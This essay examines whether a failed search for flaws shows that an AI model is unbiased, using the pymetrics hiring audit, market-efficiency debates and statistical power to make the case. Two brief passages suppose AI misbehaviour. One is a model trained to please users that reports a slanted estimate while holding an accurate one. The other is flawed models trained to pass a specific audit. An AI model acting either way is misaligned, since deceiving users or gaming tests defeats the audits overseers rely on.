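# Inferring that a model is unbiased from evaluators' failure to exploit it

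## What is the argument that an unexploited model is an unbiased one?

Researchers, regulators and companies often conclude that an AI model has no serious bias because people looked for one and found nothing they could exploit. Economists have long made the same argument about share prices. Professional investors constantly search for prices that are wrong in a predictable direction, but most fail to beat the market, so many economists infer that prices are about right. In the AI version, auditors replace investors and the model's outputs replace prices. An auditor here is anyone who searches for flaws, whether a paid firm, an academic or another AI system. A bias is one kind of flaw, an error whose direction somebody can predict, such as a forecast that usually comes out too high.

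For example, pymetrics, a company now owned by Harver, sells employers a hiring test in which applicants play online games. A model compares each applicant's play with that of the employer's current staff and decides whether to recommend the applicant. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of tools like this, and in July 2025 the test passed an audit by the firm BABL AI. The audit's main measure was the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a standard known as the four-fifths rule. Among applicants from 2024, the model selected 59.0% of Black, 57.1% of white, 54.2% of Hispanic and 53.9% of Asian applicants, so the lowest ratio among those four groups was 0.914. Women's selection rate was 0.992 times men's. In its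 public summary, *Understanding Your Assessment*, the company said the findings show compliance, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased".

Harver, the vendor, concluded that the model was "unbiased" because no gap was found. BABL AI had listed any certification that the model is "bias-free" as out of scope. Harver ran the tests itself, and BABL AI inspected documents and data samples and interviewed staff. The race of 317,513 of the roughly 475,000 applicants was unknown.

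Other vendors have publicised clean audits. HireVue (2021) announced that an auditing firm had found its assessments to "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". A month later, The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) asked whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are simply good PR.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

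1. If the model had a flaw of size x, a capable auditor who searched hard would find it.
2. Capable auditors searched.
3. They had reason to search hard, and to report whatever they found.
4. They found nothing.

Therefore the model has no flaw of size x.

In the hiring case, "x" might be an impact ratio below 0.8, and a null result (a search that ends without finding a flaw) would then leave a ratio of 0.85 possible. All four premises also have to concern the same flaw, because an auditor who is very good at spotting gaps between men and women may be useless at spotting a rare harmful behaviour. If "would find it" in the first premise means "would probably find it", the conclusion is no longer certain, and its likelihood depends on the power of the search, which is its chance of reporting a flaw of that size when the flaw is there.

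### The market version

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices always "fully reflect" the information available to traders (Fama, 1970, *Efficient Capital Markets*). Competition is supposed to bring this about. Suppose that public accounts show a $10 share to be worth $11. Traders who notice will buy, pushing the price up until there is nothing left to gain. Their buying removes the part of tomorrow's price movement that anyone could have predicted, but the price can still jump on unexpected news.

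Fama distinguished three forms of the hypothesis by the information that prices are supposed to reflect: past prices only (weak), all public information (semi-strong), or all information, public and private (strong). He called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true.

In lecture notes for a finance course, Franzoni (2026), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, writes the testable version as

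E(AR | I) = 0

where AR is the abnormal return, or what an asset earned minus what it should have earned given its risk, and I is the information a trader held beforehand. In words, nothing in I helps the trader predict whether the asset will do better or worse than it should. Franzoni considers "fully reflect" suggestive but empirically useless, since nobody can look at a price and see whether it contains all the information. Researchers can check whether anybody makes abnormal profits. So they trade a question about prices, which they cannot answer directly, for a question about traders, which they can.

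Burton Malkiel, the Princeton economist who wrote *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*, made the same inference about market prices in a 2002 debate with the behavioural economist Richard Thaler. As Knowledge at Wharton reported it, Malkiel argued that if irrational investors had pulled prices systematically away from sensible values, professionals "richly incentivized to outperform" would be able to beat the market. The argument relies on the professionals' skill, their motive to exploit mispricing, and their failure to beat the market.

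Tests of market efficiency face the joint-hypothesis problem, which Franzoni discusses. To call a return abnormal, a researcher needs a model of the normal return, so every test of the market also tests that model. Auditors of AI models face a similar problem. To call an output wrong, they need a standard for the right one, and in hiring that standard is open to dispute.

### The transfer to AI

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the idea from markets to agents. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. The agent may still be badly wrong, but as with markets, its expected error given everything you know is zero.

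Arbital's example is a superintelligent AI that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Nobody expects it to get the exact number. But it would be odd to believe that it will guess 10% too high, because the AI can also do whatever reasoning led you to that belief, and would lower its estimate accordingly. In its strongest form, the argument is that a more capable agent has already made any correction you can think of.

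A reader's comment under the article states the argument as a short proof. It assumes that the AI never knowingly leaves a bias in place, and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than humans do. If humans could predict one of those errors, the AI could too, and by the first assumption it would already have corrected it, which is a contradiction. The proof is valid, but either assumption can fail. A model that learned in training to please its users might violate the first by reporting a slanted estimate when it has an accurate one, and an outsider could then predict the slant. The second requires an AI that outperforms humans across the whole domain. Another commenter objects that discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter than people in only some ways, and the reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

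The hydrogen-atom argument infers from the agent's strength that a search for bias would be futile, whereas the hiring vendor, pymetrics, starts from a search that found nothing. A game-scoring model cannot find and correct its own errors, even those obvious to a person, so the hydrogen-atom argument doesn't support pymetrics's claim, which rests entirely on how good the auditing was.

A trader who finds a wrong price also corrects it by trading, so an absence of reported errors in a busy market may mean that traders found and removed them. When an auditor finds a flaw in a model, the flaw remains until somebody retrains the model or withdraws it. If nobody has reported a flaw, that doesn't suggest that flaws were removed, unless the developer has been finding and fixing them privately.

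### "Relative to you"

The words people most often drop from Arbital's definition are "relative to you". A companion article, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, shows why they are there by comparing a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A decent amateur could watch the older engine and see that it moved its queen more than winning required. The same amateur finds no such habit in the newer engine, and should assume that a strange-looking move is a good one. But Arbital says only that the amateur cannot detect a flaw "without machine assistance". With help from a stronger engine, the same person might well find some. The 2015 engine would then no longer be efficient relative to that observer, even though it played exactly as well as before.

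In finance, *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines a market as efficient with respect to resources S, such as time or memory, if no strategy using S can make a profit. It then models traders who can remember only the last m prices. When those traders play their best strategy, their trades can leave patterns in the price that let a trader with a longer memory make a bigger profit than was possible at the start. The market may still look efficient to the short-memory traders. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that some participants will find a market efficient simply because they cannot afford the computing needed to extract the useful information from past prices.

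The pymetrics test looks different to different observers in this way. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. When they pooled all the jobs, the result looked clean, as it had in the company's own earlier research: the model recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then analysed each position separately, as they interpret the federal guidelines to require. Of the positions with enough data, 10.62% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after a correction for multiple tests. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants.

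Pooling results across jobs can hide a racial disparity in one of them. Suppose ten jobs each have the same number of applicants, half Black and half white. A hiring algorithm recommends 58% of both groups for nine of the jobs, but 58% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for the tenth. The tenth job's impact ratio is 0.69, far below the legal threshold, but the pooled ratio is 0.97. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the dispute was only about whether the vendor had asked the right question, not about its maths.

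The data end before the period that BABL AI's audit covers, so they cannot establish what a job-by-job test of the 2024 applicants would find. A gap in selection rates is a flaw that regulators look for, but it is a bias in the strict sense only if the model underrates the people it rejects. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

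### Unbiased, inexploitable, not found

People use "unbiased" for at least three claims. They may mean that the model has no bias, that nobody can exploit a bias in it, or, much the weakest claim, that a particular auditor found no bias. Exploiting a bias means acting on it and coming out ahead after all costs. If a model has no bias, nobody can exploit one, and an auditor can find only false alarms. But an auditor can miss an exploitable bias, and a model can have a bias that nobody can exploit.

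Overpriced houses are the standard example of an error that nobody can exploit. Suppose optimists have bid up prices in a town whose main industry is about to shrink. A hedge fund may be quite sure that a particular house will lose value, but it cannot "short" the house as it could a share, by borrowing it, selling it today and buying it back next year at a lower price. It can only decline to buy, so the optimists go on setting the price, which stays predictably too high. Because anyone with money can buy an underpriced house, this kind of market corrects underpricing but not overpricing.

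The same thing can happen with shares. In the 2002 debate, Thaler described how the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its Palm division to the public and kept 95%, planning to give its shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. The two prices should have risen and fallen together, but on Palm's first day of trading its price rose sharply and 3Com's fell. Malkiel agreed that this was a real mistake, a "$1,000 bill" on the ground, but said he had tried to short Palm and could not find shares to borrow.

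Thaler complained more broadly that economists confuse two propositions, which he called "no free lunch" and "the price is right". He largely accepted the first, that nobody can easily make money by predicting prices, but denied that this makes the prices correct. He said they can be unpredictable and still "very wrong". Malkiel's evidence about professional investors supports the first proposition much better than the second.

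The gap between being unexploited and being unbiased is wider for AI models than for markets, because there is no way to bet on most of a model's flaws. A rejected applicant who suspects the model of underrating people like them cannot bet against it. They can hardly gather evidence either, because the average applicant in the pymetrics records applied 1.24 times and saw only their own results. The company could see the whole pattern, but its pooled figure showed no problem, and it had little commercial reason to keep subdividing the data until the results looked worse.

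### Weak auditors and costly auditors

The second premise fails if the auditor is weak, meaning that they lack the skill, the data or the right test and would have found nothing whether or not the flaw was there. Franzoni warns that in finance, if professional investors earn no abnormal profits, "one may conclude efficiency when the truth is lack of skill". A competent auditor can also be weak in this sense. The pooled hiring test used large samples and correct arithmetic, but another million applicants would not have helped it detect a gap confined to one job in ten.

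The third premise fails with a costly auditor, who could find the flaw but would spend more on the search than the finding is worth, and so stops early or never begins. Economists allow for this case in a milder form of the efficient market hypothesis. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), citing Jensen, describes prices that reflect information only up to the point where gathering more would cost more than it earns.

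Offering more money separates the two cases. A large enough bounty will bring the costly auditor back to work, and they will probably find the flaw if it exists. The weak auditor will take the same bounty, run the same blind test and report the same clean result. Before the bounty is raised, only the costly auditor's null result is evidence of a limit on the flaw's value to the auditor. If they are known to be capable and chose not to dig further, the flaw is probably worth less to them than the digging would have cost, though this doesn't limit the harm it could do to other people.

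## How far should a failed search lower the belief that a flaw exists?

How much a null result should lower the belief that a flaw exists depends on the search's power (its chance of reporting a flaw when there is one) and its false-alarm rate (its chance of reporting a flaw when there is none).

Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, of which 20 have a particular flaw. The audit has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, so on average the auditor flags 16 of the 20 flawed models and 4 of the 80 sound ones. That leaves 80 models with a null result, and 4 of those are flawed. A null result therefore lowers the probability that a model has the flaw from 20% to 5%.

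### The updating rule

With a single model there is no batch to count, so the 20% becomes a prior probability, meaning how likely the buyer thought the flaw was before the audit. Bayes' theorem then does the same calculation. Write F for "the flaw exists" and N for a null result:

P(F | N) = P(N | F) × P(F) / P(N)

P(not F | N) = P(N | not F) × P(not F) / P(N)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(N) and leaves the odds that the flaw exists. The auditor misses a real flaw with probability 1 − power, and finds nothing in a sound model with probability 1 − false-alarm rate. So:

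odds after = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of a null result. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. At 80% power, the fraction is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the odds to 0.053 and the probability to 5.0%, as in the batch of 100. The table gives the probability of a flaw after a null result for other priors and power levels, always with a 5% false-alarm rate.

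| Probability before the search | After a null result, 35% power | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 14.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 17.4% | 5.0% |

When a search finds no flaw, its power matters far more than its false-alarm rate. If the auditor with 80% power raised false alarms on 20% of sound models instead of 5%, a null result would still lower the buyer's belief that a flaw exists from 20% to 5.9%. A high false-alarm rate mainly makes positive results less reliable.

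The right conclusion also depends on the prior. If an audit with 80% power finds nothing, someone who began with a 20% belief in a flaw should lower it to 5.0%. Someone who began at 50% would need an audit with 95% power to reach the same figure. Browner and Newman (1987) make the same point to doctors in *Are All Significant P Values Created Equal?* by comparing a study to a diagnostic test. A clinician who knows how accurate the test is must still estimate how likely the disease was beforehand.

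If the power equals the false-alarm rate, the fraction is 1 and a null result doesn't change the belief that a flaw exists. An auditor who flags 30% of flawed and sound models alike passes 14 of the 20 flawed ones and 56 of the 80 sound ones, so 20% of the models that pass are flawed, the same share as before the audit. The pooled test of the pymetrics hiring model has power close to its false-alarm rate when a gap is confined to one job in ten. A null result can even raise suspicion. If developers trained flawed models to pass a particular test, those models might pass it more often than sound ones, and a pass would then make a flaw more likely.

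### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Statisticians often quote the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" against people who read too much into a null result. Altman and Bland (1995) used it as the title of a paper criticizing medical researchers who treat a trial with no statistically significant difference as proof that there is no difference. In one of their examples, researchers compared two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation in their own report suggested that they needed 1,800. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

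Altman and Bland put the trial's power at only 5% for the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile. A conventional significance test also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a non-significant result was 95% likely whether that difference existed or there was no difference at all. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the result gave no reason to favour either possibility. Yet around half of published papers, across several fields, wrongly conclude "no effect" from a non-significant result, according to a finding cited in *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing to estimation* (2022).

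As a general rule, though, the slogan is false, as Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in Bayesian terms in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The probability of a flaw before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. In the batch of 100 models, the auditor flags 20, of which 80% are flawed, and passes 80, of which 5% are flawed. The average is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, which is the original 20%. Since a flag raises the probability above 20%, a pass must lower it. A null result is therefore some evidence of absence, provided that the auditor flags flawed models more often than sound ones.

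A failed search may be very weak evidence that no flaw exists. If a search has a 6% chance of detecting a real flaw and a 5% chance of a false alarm, finding nothing lowers a 20% belief that a flaw exists to 19.8%. Yudkowsky gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Few animals leave fossils, so failing to find a particular animal's fossil is almost no evidence that the animal never existed.

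Altman and Bland's other main example shows how counting weak null results as strong ones can hide a real effect. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after heart attacks, only five showed a statistically significant effect. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value, yet pooling the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Even five significant results were encouraging, since 24 trials of a useless drug should produce about one by chance.

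Null results from large studies can be very informative. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, collected 169 non-significant results from trials that six leading medical journals published in 2021. For each result, they compared how well the data fitted no effect with how well they fitted the effect the trial was designed to detect. The data favoured no effect in 91.1% of cases, and by more than 100 to 1 in 52.1%. In the other 8.9%, the data favoured a treatment effect despite the non-significant result.

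These were mostly big, well-funded trials, and the ratios depend on the effect size the investigators said they were looking for. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron warn that investigators may be tempted to assume an unrealistically large effect so that a small, affordable trial looks adequate. A null result then looks like strong evidence, but only against an effect that few people should have expected. An auditor could do the same by declaring in advance that only an enormous bias counts as a flaw.

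### How many observations a search needs

An audit's power depends on the type of flaw and its size. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, it makes no sense to talk of "the" power of an experiment, because the same experiment can have high power for one outcome and low power for another. To plan a search, an auditor can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest flaw the search would find with a given power, usually 80%.

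Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, gives a simple way to calculate the minimum detectable effect for an average, such as a forecasting model's average error. An estimated average varies by chance from sample to sample, and its standard error measures how much. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor reports a bias only if the estimate is at least 1.65 standard errors above zero. A true bias of exactly 1.65 standard errors would be reported only half the time. For the auditor to report it 80% of the time, the true bias must be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable effect is 1.65 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors.

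The standard error of an average of n independent observations is the standard deviation of one observation divided by √n. Let d be the size of the bias divided by that standard deviation. The search has 80% power when d = 2.49/√n, or

n ≈ (2.49/d)²

Suppose the errors in a model's sales forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an auditor suspects that the forecasts are 1 point too high on average. Then d is 0.1, and the auditor needs about 620 forecasts. Detecting a bias of half a point takes about 2,480, because halving the bias quadruples the required sample. Raising the power to 90% changes Bloom's multiplier to 2.93 and adds 38% to the sample. An auditor who doesn't know which way the bias runs needs a two-sided test, which takes about a quarter more forecasts.

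Comparing two groups takes a larger sample because both averages are uncertain. With equal groups, the total sample has to be four times as large, so detecting a gap of d = 0.1 takes about 2,480 people. Bloom shows that moderately unequal groups raise the minimum detectable effect only slightly, with a 70/30 split making it 9% larger than an even split does. By the same formula, a 90/10 split makes it 67% larger, which matters when an auditor is checking how a model treats a small minority.

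The formula for averages is little use for a rare failure, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice once in several thousand conversations. Here the auditor counts failures and may well see none. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. In terms of power, a failure with a true rate of 3/n has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in n trials.

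The limit can be surprisingly high. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of them. A new agent has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the standard agent's risk, so the new agent could still be much worse. Lowering the limit to 0.15% would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

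All of this assumes that somebody would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a report of zero events. If the person grading a model's answers catches only half of the dangerous ones, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) points out that people also misread the limit as a cap on failures in the next batch. After 1,000 clean trials the failure rate could still be 0.3%, and at that rate the next 1,000 trials would contain more than three failures about a third of the time.

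Winkler and colleagues object more fundamentally that the rule ignores what people knew before the trials. Suppose a doctor expects the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, far less than the rule's 1.8%. Choosing a prior is harder when there is no comparable older product, as with many AI flaws. With only 10 clean trials, supposedly neutral priors can put the 95% limit anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%.

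Treating the upper limit as a best guess can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The seemingly cautious choice of the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The estimate that Winkler and colleagues thought most reasonable gave 5.3%, almost three times as high.

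### Choosing the size of the flaw beforehand

An auditor who has found nothing may try to show that the search was good by calculating its power from the result. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains why this doesn't work. Suppose the auditor estimates a bias of 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.65 needed for significance. The auditor then assumes that the true bias equals this estimate, and calculates that such an audit would reach significance 40% of the time. That figure is derived from the estimate alone, so it adds no information to it.

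Observed power also ranks audits in the wrong order. An estimate just at the significance cutoff has an observed power of 50%, while an estimate of exactly zero has an observed power of 5%. Anyone who takes high observed power as support for a null result will therefore put the most trust in the audit that came closest to finding a bias. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that the calculation is usually uninformative for a single test, but criticizes people for citing Hoenig and Heisey's paper as if it ruled out every use of observed effects.

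So the auditor has to choose the flaw size before seeing the data and on other grounds, such as the harm it would do or a legal threshold like the four-fifths rule. Hoenig and Heisey think even a flaw size chosen this way doesn't help in interpreting a finished study. In one of their examples, the estimate is 2 and the standard error is slightly over 1, so a two-sided test just misses significance. The test had 97% power to detect a true value of 4, so the updating rule would cut the odds of 4 relative to 0 by a factor of more than 30. But the data fit both values equally well, because 2 is exactly halfway between them.

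They are right about the example, but it doesn't refute the updating rule. The rule is for someone who knows only that the auditor found nothing, which is often all that a vendor publishes, or for someone deciding whether to commission an audit at all. A person who has the actual estimate should use it. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's formula does so. If z is the estimate and A is the effect chosen beforehand, both in standard errors, the likelihood ratio in favour of no effect is given by

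ln(LR) = A²/2 − zA

The ratio is 1 when the estimate falls halfway between zero and A. A trial of the drug celecoxib for colon cancer came close to this, with a ratio of 1.05. In a trial of exercise for shoulder pain, the investigators had hoped for an 8-point improvement over a single advice session but saw only 0.66 points, which gave a ratio of 982 to 1 in favor of no effect. Both trials were "negative", a label that doesn't distinguish between them.

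### Testing whether a flaw is smaller than x

In the usual test, the auditor assumes there is no bias and tries to disprove it. This suits a vendor who wants a clean result, since a small or careless study will rarely disprove anything. In an equivalence test, the auditor instead assumes the bias is at least x in either direction and has to show that it is smaller.

Hoenig and Heisey describe a simple version, due to Schuirmann. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the bias and concludes that it is smaller than x only if the whole interval lies between −x and +x. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

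In the sales forecast example, with x set at 1 percentage point and 620 forecasts, the interval extends about 0.66 points either side of the estimate. If the average error is 0.2 points, the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.86 and the model passes. If the average error is 0.5 points, the interval runs from −0.16 to 1.16. The auditor has then found no bias but has not shown that any bias is under 1 point, and needs more data. With only 100 forecasts, the interval is too wide for any model to pass.

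An equivalence test can also pass a model that has a detectable bias. If the average error over 10,000 forecasts is 0.3 points, the bias is clearly both real and below 1 point. Passing takes more data than a conventional null result, though. An auditor needs about 860 forecasts for an 80% chance of passing a model with no bias, compared with 620 for an 80% chance of catching a 1-point bias.

For rare failures, an auditor can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If they run 3,000 independent trials, would recognise a failure, and see none, they can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1% under the conditions tested.

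## What did decades of failure to beat the stock market show?

The search for investors who can beat the market goes back at least to 1933. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that in that year the economist Alfred Cowles found even the best forecasters' records were probably due to chance. Later researchers had far more data and mostly reached the same conclusion. Many economists took this as strong evidence that share prices are about right, until others asked whether the searches could have found a large pricing error at all.

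### The case for efficient prices

In early tests, researchers mostly checked whether past returns predict future ones. They measured autocorrelation, the correlation between one period's return and the next. If it is zero, knowing that a share rose yesterday doesn't help predict today's return. In a 1991 sequel to his 1970 review, Fama recalls finding positive autocorrelation in the daily returns of 23 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. But for individual shares, such patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in returns, which economists generally treated as close enough to zero.

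Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, described a weakness in this evidence. A researcher who found a profitable pattern could sell it to a money manager, while one who found nothing could still publish the null result. Published tests would then favour market efficiency even if every one was honest. Professionals might also have "secret models" much better than the simple trading rules academics tried.

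So economists looked at professional investors' results. The argument was that if good secret models existed, professionals would have them, and their funds should beat the market, at least before fees. Michael Jensen's 1968 study followed 115 mutual funds from 1945 to 1964. On average, they fell short of their benchmark by 1.1% a year after expenses and 0.4% before. According to Merton, later studies found that a fund that had beaten the market had about a 50% chance of doing so again. He concluded that undiscovered models were unlikely to explain why the efficiency hypothesis had survived so many tests.

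Professionals have not done better since. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 79% of actively managed US large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 index in 2025, and 67% did in the first half of 2026. Over 20 years the figure is 93%, according to *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster* (Ro, 2026). Many funds closed or merged, and S&P counts those as losers. Fees also explain part of the shortfall, but not all of it. *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) reports that 87% of equity mutual funds trailed their benchmarks after fees over the ten years to the end of 2025, and 71% did before fees.

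These percentages are weaker evidence about prices than they seem. Active investors as a group own the market, apart from what index funds hold, so before costs their combined return must equal the market's, however wrong prices are. If one of them gains by buying an underpriced share, another loses by selling it. Mutual funds could still win at the expense of other active investors, but *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) found that US equity funds together held nearly the market portfolio from 1984 to 2006. Their combined return was within 0.2 percentage points a year of the benchmark before expenses and about 1 point below it after expenses. Any evidence that managers can spot wrong prices therefore has to come from differences between funds.

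### An error that would take 5,000 years to detect

Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, calculated how likely the standard tests were to catch a large pricing error. He supposed that the market price equals fundamental value (the best estimate of what an asset's future payments are worth today) multiplied by an error that fades slowly. In logarithms:

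p(t) = p\*(t) + u(t)

u(t) = a × u(t − 1) + v(t)

Here p is the price, p\* is fundamental value, u is the error, v is the new error that arrives each month, and a is the fraction of last month's error that remains. Summers set the standard deviation of u at 0.28, so the market is typically wrong by close to 30%. He set a at 0.98, so 2% of any error disappears each month and half is gone in about three years.

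When the price is too high, later returns are on average slightly too low, so the error should produce negative autocorrelation in monthly returns. Its size is

autocorrelation = −(1 − a)² × var(u) / var(z)

where z is the monthly return above its normal level. With var(u) = 0.08 and var(z) = 0.004, this comes to −(0.0004 × 0.08)/0.004, or −0.008.

Summers puts the standard error of an autocorrelation estimate from fifty years of monthly data at 0.042, about five times the effect. By the methods of the previous section, a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the effect about 5.4% of the time. A null result should therefore lower a 50% belief in errors of this kind to 49.9%.

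A test has a 50% chance of detecting an autocorrelation whose true value is 1.96 standard errors from zero. With n months of data, the standard error is about 1/√n, so an autocorrelation of 0.008 requires (1.96/0.008)², or about 60,000 months, which is just over 5,000 years. Reaching the usual standard of 80% power would take about 10,200 years.

The error in this example accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in monthly returns, and news accounts for the rest. Even if the error accounted for all the variation, the autocorrelation would be only −0.01.

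Summers then imagined a tester who knows the market's true value every month, which no real tester could know, and checks whether returns are higher when prices are too low. If the market is undervalued by 28% and the error fades by 2% a month, next month's expected return is 0.56 percentage points above normal. But monthly returns have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so even with 50 years of data, this tester would miss the error half the time. If the error faded by 1% a month, the tester would miss it more than five times in six.

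Studies of how prices react to news are even less likely to detect this error. Many found that prices respond almost at once to announcements, leaving no predictable profit for anyone who trades afterwards. But prices in Summers's model also respond at once to news about fundamentals, while the old error stays in place. Both hypotheses predict this finding, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

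Tests of returns failed to detect that a British government bond called Electricity 3% was overpriced. Stephen Schaefer compared its payments with those of another portfolio and showed that the other portfolio was certain to leave investors better off over the period, whatever their tax position. But the returns on both varied too much from period to period for the average difference to be statistically significant. Few assets can be checked by comparing payments, because future payments are usually unknown. Nobody knows, for example, what a company will pay its shareholders over the next 30 years.

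### Why competition may leave the error in place

Summers argues that traders' greater motivation "does not explain how speculators become aware of profit opportunities", although it is the usual reason given for expecting them to find what economists' tests miss. Traders have the same price history as economists, so if the error leaves no detectable trace in 50 years of returns, they can't learn about it from returns either. The same arguments that persuade economists may also lead cautious traders to dismiss an error they suspect.

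Even a trader who knew about the error would find it risky to bet on. Suppose the market is undervalued by 28% and the error fades at Summers's rate. Over the next year the trader can expect about 6 percentage points more than the normal return, but the market's yearly return has a standard deviation of about 20 points. In roughly two years out of five, the trader would earn less than the normal return despite being right about the error. Traders who dislike risk will therefore bet only modest sums, and Summers expects the error to persist unless a great many people notice it.

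In Arbital's terms, Summers's market is close to efficient relative to traders who see only past returns, even though its prices are typically wrong by almost 30%.

Summers acknowledges that none of this establishes that real prices contain such errors. He offers some indirect evidence, including closed-end funds, which hold a portfolio of securities and issue a fixed number of their own shares. Anybody can add up the portfolio's value, yet the fund's shares often trade for less. This is hard to reconcile with prices always equaling fundamental value, but it doesn't show that the whole market is mispriced by 30%.

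### Better tests

Robert Stambaugh, commenting on Summers's paper, pointed out that pricing errors that take years to fade should be easier to see in returns measured over years. Fama and French tested this in 1988. As Fama recounts, they found autocorrelations of about −0.25 to −0.4 in three- to five-year returns, roughly what Summers's model predicts. But 60 years of data contain only twelve separate five-year periods, and the pattern disappeared when they left out 1926 to 1940. Fama called the long-horizon tests "largely fruitless".

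In *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*, Poterba and Summers (1988) simulated 25,000 price histories of 720 months each, added a pricing error that took 2.9 years to halve, and measured how often each available test detected it. They set every test's false-alarm rate at 5%. One of the better tests, the variance ratio, compares the variance of returns over different horizons. This variance grows in proportion to the length of the period if price changes are independent, but more slowly if prices contain errors that later reverse.

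| Test | Power if the error causes 25% of return variance | Power if it causes 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Month-to-month autocorrelation | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Best long-horizon regression | 7.1% | 15.9% |
| Best variance ratio | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.6% | 24.0% |

The likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful test theoretically possible, but it reaches that power only if the researcher knows the exact process that generated the data. Even then, it misses the larger error 76% of the time, and a researcher who thought the error had a 50% chance of existing should lower that only to 44% after a null result.

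Poterba and Summers sensibly concluded that researchers should accept a false-alarm rate above the customary 5% in exchange for fewer misses. Their best estimate for actual US prices was that temporary components had a standard deviation of 15% to 25% of the market's value and caused more than half of the monthly variance. They still could not reject the hypothesis of no temporary component at conventional levels. An economist who reported only the significance test would have published another failure to reject market efficiency, even though the best estimate from the same data was a large pricing error.

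### Telling luck from skill

Tests of fund managers are also short of data. Suppose a manager's skill adds 1% a year, and luck gives the fund's yearly return, relative to its benchmark, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The effect size d is then 0.2, and by Bloom's formula an auditor needs (2.49/0.2)², or about 155 years of returns, for an 80% chance of detecting the skill. With 20 years of returns, the chance falls to about 23%, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8% a year.

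Merton conceded much of this. Fund returns vary so much, he wrote, that the studies could not rule out that managers had enough skill to earn the 0.25% to 1% a year they charged. He thought this mattered to the fund industry but not to the broader question of whether prices are approximately right. Summers replied that managers who could identify over- and undervalued markets would be unable to prove it in the periods over which people usually judge them.

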